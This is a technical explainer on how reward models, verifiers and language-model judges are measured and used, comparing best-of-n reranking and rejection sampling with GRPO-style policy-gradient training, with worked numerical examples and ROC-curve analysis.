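# What makes a scorer good for reranking outputs versus for training on them

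## What is a scorer, and how is it used to pick outputs or to train a model?

A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, some better than others. A scorer is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers can have the model produce several answers and show the user only the one with the highest score, which leaves the model unchanged. They can also train the model on the scores, so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. In both cases, the model that produces the answers is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

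Suppose a policy writes 16 solutions to one maths problem. Four are correct and twelve are wrong. The scorer has no answer key. For each solution it returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the solution is correct:

| Solutions | Scores |
|---|---|
| 4 correct | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |
| 12 wrong | 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 |

To answer a user, a system would return the solution at 0.90 and discard the other fifteen. A training run would use all sixteen, making solutions with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, including the correct solution at 0.40 and five wrong ones.

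### Kinds of scorer

A reward model learns its scores from preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual design: a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, r. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

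P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 73%. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Lowering the average loss over many pairs pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

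Adding 5 to every score would leave all these probabilities unchanged. Preference data can therefore determine only the differences between scores, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. A score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Where answers are right or wrong, developers can label each solution separately and train a model to predict the label. Lambert calls this an outcome reward model. Its output is a probability of correctness, like the scores in the table. (Process reward models, a close relative, grade the individual steps of a solution.)

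A verifier is a scorer that checks whether an output is correct, and it often needs no learning. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a rule compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier usually runs tests. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) builds several verifiers for the same programming problems, one from the public tests of the LiveCodeBench benchmark, one from its private tests and one from both, so a program can pass one verifier and fail another. Test-based verifiers can also be wrong because tests cover only some of the cases a program may encounter.

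Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. The judge may compare answers and pick the best, or rate one answer on a scale. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of prompt on each judge they evaluated and reported whichever worked better. A rubric makes the judge's task more specific by listing the criteria that an answer to a given prompt should meet. The score then depends on how many of those criteria the judge finds satisfied. Malik and colleagues used such rubrics when they had GPT-4o decide whether answers had complied with unsafe requests.

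### Picking an output

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a scorer. The policy draws n outputs for a prompt, the scorer rates each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model used this way as a reranker.

Best-of-n can succeed only if at least one of the n outputs is correct. The probability of this is called coverage, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives it as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single output is correct. With p at 25% and n at 16, coverage is 99%. If best-of-16 answers correctly less than 99% of the time, the scorer is sometimes picking a wrong output when a correct one is available.

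A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can leave several outputs tied for the top score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses a rule that submits one of the accepted outputs at random and gives no answer if the verifier accepts none.

Rejection sampling draws outputs from the policy one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. The number of draws varies from prompt to prompt, whereas best-of-n fixes it in advance. In the maths example, a threshold of 0.6 would let through six of the 16 solutions, three of them correct. A policy that keeps producing solutions in those proportions would need 2.7 draws on average, and half of its returned answers would be correct, up from a quarter without the scorer. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies both rejection sampling and best-of-n as ways of using extra computation when answering.

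"Rejection sampling" has another meaning in the training literature. Lambert uses it for collecting the top-scoring outputs and then fine-tuning the model on them, which changes the model's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm GRPO, calls a version of this procedure "rejection sampling fine-tuning", a longer name that avoids the confusion.

### Training on the scores

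Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient, which raises the probability of outputs that did better than average and lowers the probability of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used version. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one update into four steps.

1. The current policy writes a group of outputs to one prompt.
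2. The scorer gives each output a number r.
3. Group normalisation converts each number into an "advantage", A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation). Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator in case all the scores are equal.
4. The optimiser adjusts the policy's weights. For each output there is a direction in which the weights can move to make that output more probable (the gradient of its log-probability). The optimiser multiplies that direction by A, averages over the group, and takes a small step.

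The 16 scores in the table have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The correct solution at 0.90 gets an advantage of +1.6, the wrong solution at 0.85 gets +1.4, and the correct one at 0.40 gets −0.4. The four wrong solutions at 0.50 get zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages them. If the scorer had been a 0/1 verifier that accepted every solution above 0.6, the six accepted solutions would each get +1.29 and the other ten would each get −0.77.

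GRPO uses the group mean in place of a second network. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains a separate value model, about the same size as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set proportion in one round.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all outputs pass or nearly all fail. If only one solution in 16 passes a 0/1 verifier, its advantage is +3.9; if eight pass, each of those eight gets +1. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that avoids this extra weighting by subtracting the mean without dividing.

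Training usually includes a brake as well. Since the scorer is imperfect, developers often do not want the policy to stray too far from the model they started with, and they keep a frozen copy of it as a reference. The quantity that training maximises is then

average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL divergence in this formula is the average log ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, taken over the policy's own outputs. An output that has become twice as likely contributes ln 2, or 0.69, to the average. The coefficient λ sets how strongly drift is penalized. PPO-based systems typically subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. In training, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and used a coefficient of 0.04. Lambert notes that many later projects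 that train models to reason omit the penalty.

The update changes the policy slightly, and the next group of outputs comes from the changed policy. Over a long training run, the scorer must rate outputs that its own earlier scores helped produce. Reranking is easier for a scorer because the policy stays fixed however many outputs it rates.

### Measuring a scorer

All but one of the usual measures compare the scores with the ground-truth reward, which is the quality we actually want. In the maths example, this is correctness. Qualities like helpfulness can't be observed directly, so experimenters often use a stronger scorer's scores as the ground truth.

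Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the scorer puts the better output first. In the table, the scorer correctly orders 38 of the 48 pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, an accuracy of 79%. This figure depends on which pairs are included. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy for any chosen distribution of pairs. They warn that accuracy on a benchmark's ready-made pairs may mislead if those outputs differ much from "on-policy" outputs, which are sampled from the current policy during training.

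Unlike the other measures, reward variance does not use the ground truth. It measures how far the scores spread over the outputs the current policy is likely to produce for one prompt. For the 16 solutions it is 0.0625, the square of the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues point out that it also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn outputs, so it measures how strongly the scorer separates outputs. Multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, so scorers need a common scale before their variances can be compared. Reward variance differs from the noise in gradient estimates, which the reinforcement learning literature also calls variance.

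A scorer is calibrated when its scores, read as probabilities, match how often the outputs are correct. The six solutions scored above 0.6 average 0.78, but only half are correct, so this scorer is overconfident. A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Here it is 0.21, and 0 would be perfect. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) also computes the Brier score on the selected answers alone, because those are what a user sees.

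A scorer that accepts or rejects outputs has a true positive rate, which is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and a false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. At a threshold of 0.6, the example scorer accepts three of the four correct solutions and three of the twelve wrong ones, so its rates are 75% and 25%. Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.5. Rad and colleagues explain that J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that is no better than chance, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

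Raising the threshold to 0.78 gives a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 8%, while lowering it to 0.3 gives 100% and 58%. The ROC curve plots the two rates at every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. Random guessing traces the diagonal, and J is the height of the curve above that diagonal at a given threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example this is again 38 out of 48, or 0.79.

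### One checkpoint for both jobs

People often use the same scorer both to rerank outputs and to supply the reward for training. Lambert's summary of how people use a Bradley–Terry reward model lists these as alternative uses of one trained model. Training a good reward model takes a lot of preference data, and many teams download a public checkpoint instead.

Developers tend to choose a scorer by its accuracy. Razin and colleagues observe that current reward-model benchmarks focus mostly on this property. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, for example, the scorer's main task is to pick the one correct answer out of four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The results are averaged over six domains into one headline figure. Developers would use this same figure whether they wanted a scorer for reranking or for training.

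The best scorer for picking outputs might be a mediocre choice for training a model, and vice versa. Best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring output, so correct ordering among the highest scores probably matters most. A policy gradient uses the size of every score in the group, and it changes the model whose outputs the scorer must rate next. The spread of the scores, their calibration and their resistance to exploitation could therefore matter more in training.

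## What does each use read from the scores?

Changing the scores and checking whether the outcome changes shows which features of a scorer matter for a given use. Best-of-n selects the same output after almost any change that keeps the outputs in the same order. Fewer changes leave policy-gradient training unaffected, and which ones do depends on how the training algorithm processes the scores.

### Changes that make no difference

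Suppose every score for a prompt goes through the same strictly increasing function, such as doubling, or taking logarithms of positive scores. The output that was on top stays on top, so best-of-n returns the same answer. The function can even differ from prompt to prompt, because best-of-n never compares scores across prompts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact chance that best-of-n returns an output y when no two outputs tie:

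P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

F(y) is the probability that a fresh sample from the policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a scorer that orders every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are.

Rounding scores can hurt best-of-n by creating ties. A judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 may give the best output the same score as several worse ones, so best-of-n picks among them at random. Rejection sampling is more sensitive than best-of-n to a shift in scores because it compares each score with a fixed threshold. Adding 0.1 to every score lets more outputs through unless someone also raises the threshold by 0.1.

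A policy gradient works with the distance between each score and the average. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt raises the average by the same amount, and the distances stay the same. This suits reward models trained on preferences, whose scores are fixed only up to such a constant. Multiplying the scores by 10, on the other hand, makes the gradient ten times larger, much like raising the learning rate. (The popular Adam optimiser divides gradients by a running estimate of their size, which cancels much of any scale factor common to all prompts.)

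Group normalisation removes the scale of each prompt's scores too. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a short proof. If every score r becomes ar + b, with a positive, then the group mean μ becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation σ becomes aσ. The new advantage is

((ar + b) − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (r − μ) / σ

which is the old one. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports a check on frozen groups of responses, in which shifting and stretching the scores did not systematically change the training coefficients. Relative spacing survives this operation. If the gap between the best and second-best outputs is twice the gap between the second and third, it will still be twice as large after normalisation.

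When a group has only two outputs, normalisation always turns the higher score into +1 and the lower one into −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that this leaves only the sign of the difference. Training on normalised pairs therefore ignores the size of the gap between scores, just as best-of-n does.

| Change to the scores for one prompt | Best-of-n | Gradient, mean subtracted | Gradient, group-normalised |
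|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply by a positive number | No effect | Rescales the update | No effect |
| Change the spacing but keep the order | No effect | Changes the update | Changes the update, except in groups of two |
| Change the order | Can change the answer | Changes the update | Changes the update |

Removing scale makes a trivial difference in scores indistinguishable from a small but meaningful one. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, gives the example of a group of 12 outputs in which eleven have the same score and one scores slightly lower. However slight the difference, the lower-scoring output gets an advantage of −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1. The paper instead divides by one scale for the whole batch, which preserves the ratios between advantages in different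 groups.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same problem in training language-model agents, which received a small extra reward at each step. In groups where every attempt at the task had failed, steps differed only in this reward and other minor terms, and normalisation scaled those differences up to advantages as large as 5 to 9 in either direction.

Many training rewards are sums, and the invariance applies only to the total. Suppose output a scores 1 for correctness and 0 for style, while output b scores 0 and 0.8. Output a wins by 1 to 0.8. If the style scores are doubled, b wins by 1.6 to 1, and both reranking and training favour b instead. *MO-GRPO* avoids this in training by normalising each component before summing.

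### Four outputs and two scorers

A small example shows the difference between order, scale and spacing. A policy can produce four outputs, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and true qualities 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, so its average quality is 0.31. Scorer A ranks the outputs perfectly, but its scores range only from 0.50 to 0.53. Scorer B scores each output at its true quality, except that it swaps the scores of the two worst.

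In best-of-n, A always picks the best output drawn. In best-of-2, B picks the wrong output when the draws are the two worst outputs, which happens with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. It then returns an output of quality 0 instead of 0.3. Best-of-2 therefore reaches an average quality of 0.481 with A and 0.409 with B.

For training, each output has a logit, a number that the policy turns into a probability (the higher an output's logit relative to the others, the more probable the output). Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give the rate at which a policy gradient changes these logits. If each output has its own independent logit, the rate is

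π(y) × (r(y) − mean score)

where π(y) is the output's current probability and the mean is the policy's average score. In a real network outputs share parameters, so a push on one output also moves similar ones.

The mean score is 0.51 for A and 0.34 for B. The last two columns show each gradient divided by the standard deviation of the scores (0.01 for A and 0.304 for B), as group normalisation would do in a very large group.

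| Probability | True quality | Score A | Score B | Gradient A | Gradient B | Normalised A | Normalised B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.004 | −0.016 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | −0.102 | 0 | −0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | +0.002 | +0.052 | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.00 | +0.002 | +0.066 | +0.20 | +0.22 |

Before normalisation, B is much better for training than A, despite its ranking error. Its score variance is about 0.092, against 0.0001 for A, and its gradient is 27 times as long. True quality initially rises at 0.0099 per unit of training time with B and 0.00075 with A, which makes B 13 times as fast. Each rate is the sum, over all logits, of the logit's rate of change multiplied by its effect on average quality.

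After normalisation, the speeds are 0.032 for B and 0.075 for A, so A is more than twice as fast and B's entire lead came from scale. With the scales matched, the effect of B's ranking error is visible. B's scores mostly push down the second-worst output and hardly push down the worst, whose probability even rises slightly at first. Scorer A is marginally faster than the true qualities would be (0.073 after normalisation).

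This result depends on A's gaps of 0.01 being reliable. If A's scores contained random noise of similar size, normalisation would magnify it by the same factor of 100.

The spacing between scores still matters after normalisation. Squaring the true qualities gives 0, 0.09, 0.36 and 1, which keeps the order, so best-of-n would still pick the same output. But the best output's normalised advantage rises from 2.15 to 2.69, while the second-best's falls from 0.90 to 0.54. Training on the squared scores would therefore make the policy favour the best output more strongly.

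### The policy that training aims for

The gradients above describe only the first moments of training. One can also ask where training with a KL penalty would end up if it ran to completion. Papers on this problem usually write β, not λ, for the penalty's coefficient and π0 for the reference model. If the policy could take any form at all, the optimum would be

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is known as exponential tilting. The proof in Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, takes a few lines. For any policy q, the quantity being maximised equals β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is largest when q equals π*, where the divergence is zero. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution,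 and that control theorists had derived it by 2007, well before work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimum, because the constant cancels in Z. Multiplying the scores by a positive factor has the same effect as dividing β by that factor, since the formula contains the scores only as r/β. With β = 0.1, the optimum for scorer B has an average true quality of 0.98, while the optimum for scorer A has 0.34, barely above the starting point. If β is made about 30 times smaller for A, to match the ratio of the standard deviations, A's optimum reaches 0.96.

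In practice, the same β is used for every prompt, but its effect varies a lot between prompts. For a 0/1 verifier, Dymetman calculates that making 90% of outputs pass requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time.

### Reinforcement learning as rejection sampling

With a 0/1 verifier, exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each accepted output by e^(1/β), leaves that of each rejected output unchanged, and then rescales. As β approaches 0, the total probability of the accepted outputs approaches 1, while their relative proportions stay the same. The limit is the original model's distribution restricted to accepted outputs, which is what rejection sampling produces. Dorner and colleagues prove this for a reward that is 1 when a score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

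In the earlier maths example, where a threshold of 0.6 accepted six of 16 solutions, the optimal trained policy would pass the verifier 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.2. As β falls, its share of correct solutions approaches 50%, the same as for rejection sampling. Training to this optimum avoids repeated draws at answering time but doesn't produce better answers than rejection sampling.

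Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own accepted outputs was competitive with reinforcement learning. Dorner and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for this finding. Their result also suggests that the verifier's ROC curve might limit both methods in the same way.

### Best-of-n and its KL cost

When every individual output is rare, the formula from Beirami and colleagues implies that best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by about n × F(y)^(n−1), where F(y) is the percentile of y's score. This is exponential tilting with log F(y) as the score and β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n therefore does roughly what KL-regularised training would ideally do if each score were replaced with the logarithm of its percentile.

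*BOND* (2024) trains a policy to match the best-of-n distribution, and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) does the same with an objective that depends only on how the scores rank the outputs. So training doesn't have to depend on the distances between scores, although the usual policy gradients do because they average the scores themselves.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* also notes that best-of-n is not the optimum for the original scores, though the difference can be small. In the four-output example, best-of-16 with scorer A gives an average quality of 0.925. The highest average possible at the same KL divergence from the original model is 0.930, which the exponentially tilted policy reaches when it uses the true qualities as scores. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two distributions become close as outputs grow longer, if n grows exponentially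 with their length. The proof assumes a simplified setting where the optimal policy treats each token independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the comparison to models with memory.

An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports the theory. The paper measures how ground-truth reward grows with the number of comparisons used to train a reward model, and finds the same growth pattern, proportional to the square root of a logarithm, for both best-of-n and exponential tilting. However, the experiment implemented tilting by reweighting samples from the original model, so it did not update a policy.

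The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model has a well-known formula:

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is 1.84 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The formula comes from averaging the logarithm of n × F(y)^(n−1) over the outputs that best-of-n returns, where F(y) is the percentile of output y. The factor n contributes log n, and F(y)^(n−1) contributes −(n − 1)/n because the winning output's log percentile is −1/n on average.

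Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, since a policy rarely writes the same text twice. With short answers, the bound can be far too high. If a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. In the four-output example, the true divergence for best-of-16 is 1.68 nats, and it can't exceed 2.30 for any n.

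The derivation also assumes no ties, so it doesn't apply to a 0/1 verifier. For such a verifier, the divergence of best-of-n is at most −log(pass rate). Dymetman derives this value as the KL divergence from the original model after restricting it to accepted outputs. If six of 16 solutions pass, the bound is 0.98 nats.

The direction of the divergence also matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n when the two distributions are swapped. At n = 16 this is 12.2 nats, which is large because best-of-16 almost never returns the low-ranked outputs that the original model often produces.

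None of these KL divergences depends on whether the scorer is right. The no-ties formula gives 1.84 nats both for a perfect scorer and for one that ranks outputs at random. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that for exponential tilting with uniformly distributed scores, exchanging scores among outputs leaves the KL divergence the same, while the true quality can collapse. A small KL divergence therefore shows that the policy hasn't moved far, but not that its outputs have improved.

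### Why the two uses still differ in practice

If reranking and idealised training are this similar, the practical differences must come from factors that the ideal leaves out or that don't affect best-of-n. One is the spacing of the scores, which affects both the gradient and the tilted optimum but not best-of-n.

Real training also stops long before it reaches an optimum. Scorers A and B agree on the best output, so with a small enough β, training on either would eventually lead the policy to it. But in a run of fixed length without normalisation, training on B would bring the policy much closer to that output.

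Even a long training run may miss the ideal policy, because a network can't represent every distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model of 27 three-token sequences and a verifier that accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The policy has to choose the last token without access to the first. At β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on one accepted sequence, whereas rejection sampling would have kept all nine accepted sequences in their original proportions. Dymetman presents this collapse as a qualitative prediction for larger models, not a theorem. Without a KL penalty, there is no single ideal policy, because every policy that produces only accepted outputs has the same average reward, including one that always gives the same answer.

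The most important difference is probably that training changes the policy. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was, which follows from the formula of Beirami and colleagues, but exponential tilting has no such limit. Suppose one output in a million wrongly scores 1 and all the others score 0. Best-of-16 would return the bad output at most 16 times in a million, while the tilted optimum at β = 0.05 would return it 99.8% of the time.

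A short training run would probably never sample that output at its initial probability. But the policy uses the same parameters for all outputs, so rewarding similar, more common ones can raise its probability until the policy starts to produce it. The scorer's mistake then becomes part of the training signal. Reranking doesn't change the policy, so drawing n samples makes the output at most n times as likely to appear as it is in a single sample.

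## What does best-of-n need from a scorer?

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfect ranker is optimal for best-of-n, since it always returns the best of the n outputs. If answers are either right or wrong, its accuracy equals coverage.

Real scorers are much worse than this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. The judges accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 51% of the wrong ones. How much such errors hurt best-of-n depends on where in the ranking they fall. Best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring output, so it loses nothing if the scorer misorders the low-scoring ones, but if a wrong output scores highest, the user receives it.

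### Precision among the highest scores

Dorner and colleagues derive the exact accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-n for a single prompt whose answers are either right or wrong. Rejection sampling is the simpler case. Let p be the chance that a single output is correct, and let T and F be the scorer's true and false positive rates at a given threshold. A fresh output is correct and accepted with probability Tp, and wrong and accepted with probability F(1 − p). Rejection sampling returns the first accepted output, so

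accuracy = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

average number of draws = 1 / (Tp + F(1 − p))

The scorer affects accuracy only through T/F, the ratio of the rate at which it accepts correct outputs to the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The odds that the returned answer is correct are T/F times the odds for a single draw. If the policy is right 30% of the time, its odds are 3 to 7. A scorer with a T/F of 5 raises them to 15 to 7, or an accuracy of 68%.

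Raising the threshold usually buys accuracy at the price of more draws. On the ROC curve, it means moving down and to the left, towards the origin, where the scorer accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at the origin, T/F approaches the slope of the curve there. Writing m for that slope, the accuracy approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

The slope measures how much more often correct outputs reach the very highest scores than wrong outputs do. With p at 30%, a slope of 5 gives a ceiling of 68% and a slope of 50 gives 96%. Dorner and colleagues prove that as n grows, best-of-n approaches the same ceiling, so extra sampling cannot make up for a low slope.

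The ceiling is 100% if some correct outputs score higher than every wrong output. This is true of the 16 maths solutions from the first example, where a correct solution has the top score of 0.90. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.87 would increase the accuracy of rejection sampling from 50% to 100%, but it would also increase the average number of draws from 2.7 to 16.

A good slope helps less on hard prompts. If the policy is right only 1% of the time, a slope of 50 gives a ceiling of 34%. A benchmark average doesn't show how many prompts are this hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

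### Why the area under the curve can mislead

An overall measure can favour the wrong scorer, as two invented examples show. Scorer C gives a high score to 80% of correct outputs and 16% of wrong ones. Scorer D gives a high score to 50% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones. Each gives all other outputs the same low score, and best-of-n breaks ties at random.

C has the larger area under the ROC curve, 0.82 against 0.745, and the higher Youden's J, 0.64 against 0.49. But its slope at the origin is 5, while D's is 50. With a policy that is right 30% of the time, best-of-n achieves these accuracies:

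| n | Scorer C | Scorer D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 58% | 56% |
| 8 | 66% | 76% |
| 16 | 68% | 90% |
| 64 | 68% | 96% |

A developer who chose by area under the curve would pick C, which is the right choice for n up to 4 but an increasingly poor one as n grows beyond that.

For best-of-2, the area under the curve is exactly the right measure. If both outputs are correct, the answer is correct whichever one the scorer picks. If only one is correct, the scorer picks it with probability equal to the area. The accuracy is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p) × area, where p is the probability that a single output is correct.

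For larger n, Dorner and colleagues express the accuracy as an integral over the whole ROC curve:

accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The integral, which runs from 0 to 1, adds up the ways a wrong output can win. A wrong output whose score sits at false positive rate F wins only if the other n − 1 outputs all score lower, which each does with probability ψ(F). As n grows, ψ(F)^(n−1) shrinks towards zero everywhere except near F = 0, so the result depends mostly on the top of the ranking. In best-of-16, the winner sits on average at the 94th percentile of what the policy produces. Ranking accuracy over random pairs therefore mostly tests the scorer on outputs that best-of-16 would discard.

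Pooling outputs from many prompts can also make the area misleading. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* looked at a scorer for code patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The scorer tended to give higher scores to all patches for the easier issues. Its area was 0.79 with all issues pooled but 0.75 among patches for the same issue. Since best-of-n only compares outputs for the same prompt, 0.75 is the relevant figure.

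### Results at small n do not predict results at large n

The table above also shows that a test with few draws can favor the wrong scorer. Anyone who tested C and D with only two to four draws would conclude that C was slightly better.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any scorer with a ceiling below 100% and any fixed n, there are other scorers that match its best-of-n accuracy as closely as one likes up to that n, some with a ceiling of zero and others with a ceiling of 100%.

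The proof changes the ROC curve only very close to the origin. Suppose that p is 30% and that one in every 10,000 wrong outputs scores higher than every correct output. Best-of-16 draws such an output about 0.1% of the time, too rarely for anyone testing at n = 16 to notice. Best-of-10,000 draws at least one about half the time, and accuracy falls toward zero as n grows further. If instead one in every 10,000 correct outputs scored higher than every wrong output, accuracy would rise toward 100%.

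Accuracy can fall with n only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere from left to right. On a concave curve, a higher score always means an equal or higher chance of being correct. Assuming concavity therefore rules out a collapse, but it doesn't make prediction possible, because the ceiling could still be 100%. (Experiments in which best-of-n gets worse as n rises come up later, with other kinds of over-optimisation.)

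In the same paper, Dorner and colleagues observed this divergence with real models. They drew 1,000 answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Other language models acted as verifiers, reasoning about each answer and then rating it from 0 to 10. On one question, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers, best-of-n had almost the same accuracy with every verifier up to n = 3. At larger n, the accuracies diverged, in line with the slopes of the verifiers' ROC curves near the origin.

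The pattern also appeared on the full GSM8K test set. The verifiers Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave the same accuracy with few draws but clearly different accuracy with more. A pilot with only a few draws per question could not have revealed the difference.

### Rejection sampling gets more from the same number of draws

Rejection sampling and best-of-n have the same maximum accuracy, but rejection sampling can reach it with fewer draws. With scorer D and a threshold that accepts only high scores, rejection sampling is right 96% of the time and takes 6.4 draws on average. Best-of-n is right 68% of the time with 6 draws and 72% with 7, and it takes 26 draws to come within one percentage point of rejection sampling.

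Rejection sampling saves draws because it stops once it accepts an output, which leaves more draws for cases where the early outputs are rejected. Best-of-n uses all n draws even if the first output already has a high score, and it returns a low-scoring output if none of the n scores high.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for the same average number of draws, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n whenever the ROC curve is concave. The theorem covers one prompt at a time, with a threshold chosen to match that average. People may use rejection sampling less than best-of-n because developers can control its compute only indirectly, through the threshold, and because its draws are hard to run in parallel.

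The GSM8K experiments support the theorem. On one question, Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers, and either the same model or a much larger Llama 4 model scored them. Accuracies predicted from the estimated ROC curves were within one percentage point of the measured ones. Rejection sampling beat best-of-n with both verifiers, even though the smaller verifier's curve was not fully concave. This suggests that the theorem also holds for some curves that are not fully concave.

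Dorner and colleagues then ran both methods on all of GSM8K and MATH-500, using answers from Qwen3-1.7B. They stopped rejection sampling after 25 draws and counted the question as wrong if the verifier had accepted none of them. Even with this limit, rejection sampling did better on both benchmarks for the same average compute. Best-of-n caught up when the number of draws was large, as expected since the two methods have the same ceiling.

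### Verifiers that only accept or reject

Many verifiers have no adjustable threshold. A program either passes the tests or fails them. For the rule of submitting a random accepted output, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula, which counts giving no answer as a failure:

success = (Tp / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^n), where a = Tp + F(1 − p)

Here a is the chance that the verifier accepts a single output. The second bracket is the chance that it accepts at least one of the n outputs, and Tp/a is the chance that an accepted output is correct. As n grows, the success rate rises towards Tp/a, which is also the accuracy of rejection sampling.

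The formula implies that missed correct outputs matter most when n is small and false accepts matter most when n is large. False accepts lower success by at most n × F compared with a verifier that has the same T but never accepts a wrong output. With an F of 1% and four draws, that is at most four percentage points. If scorer D acted as this kind of verifier, success at n = 4 would be only 47%, mainly because D accepts just half of the correct outputs. At n = 16 it would be 89%, and further draws would add little. A strict verifier can even lower success when there is only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single patch through a language-model verifier cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

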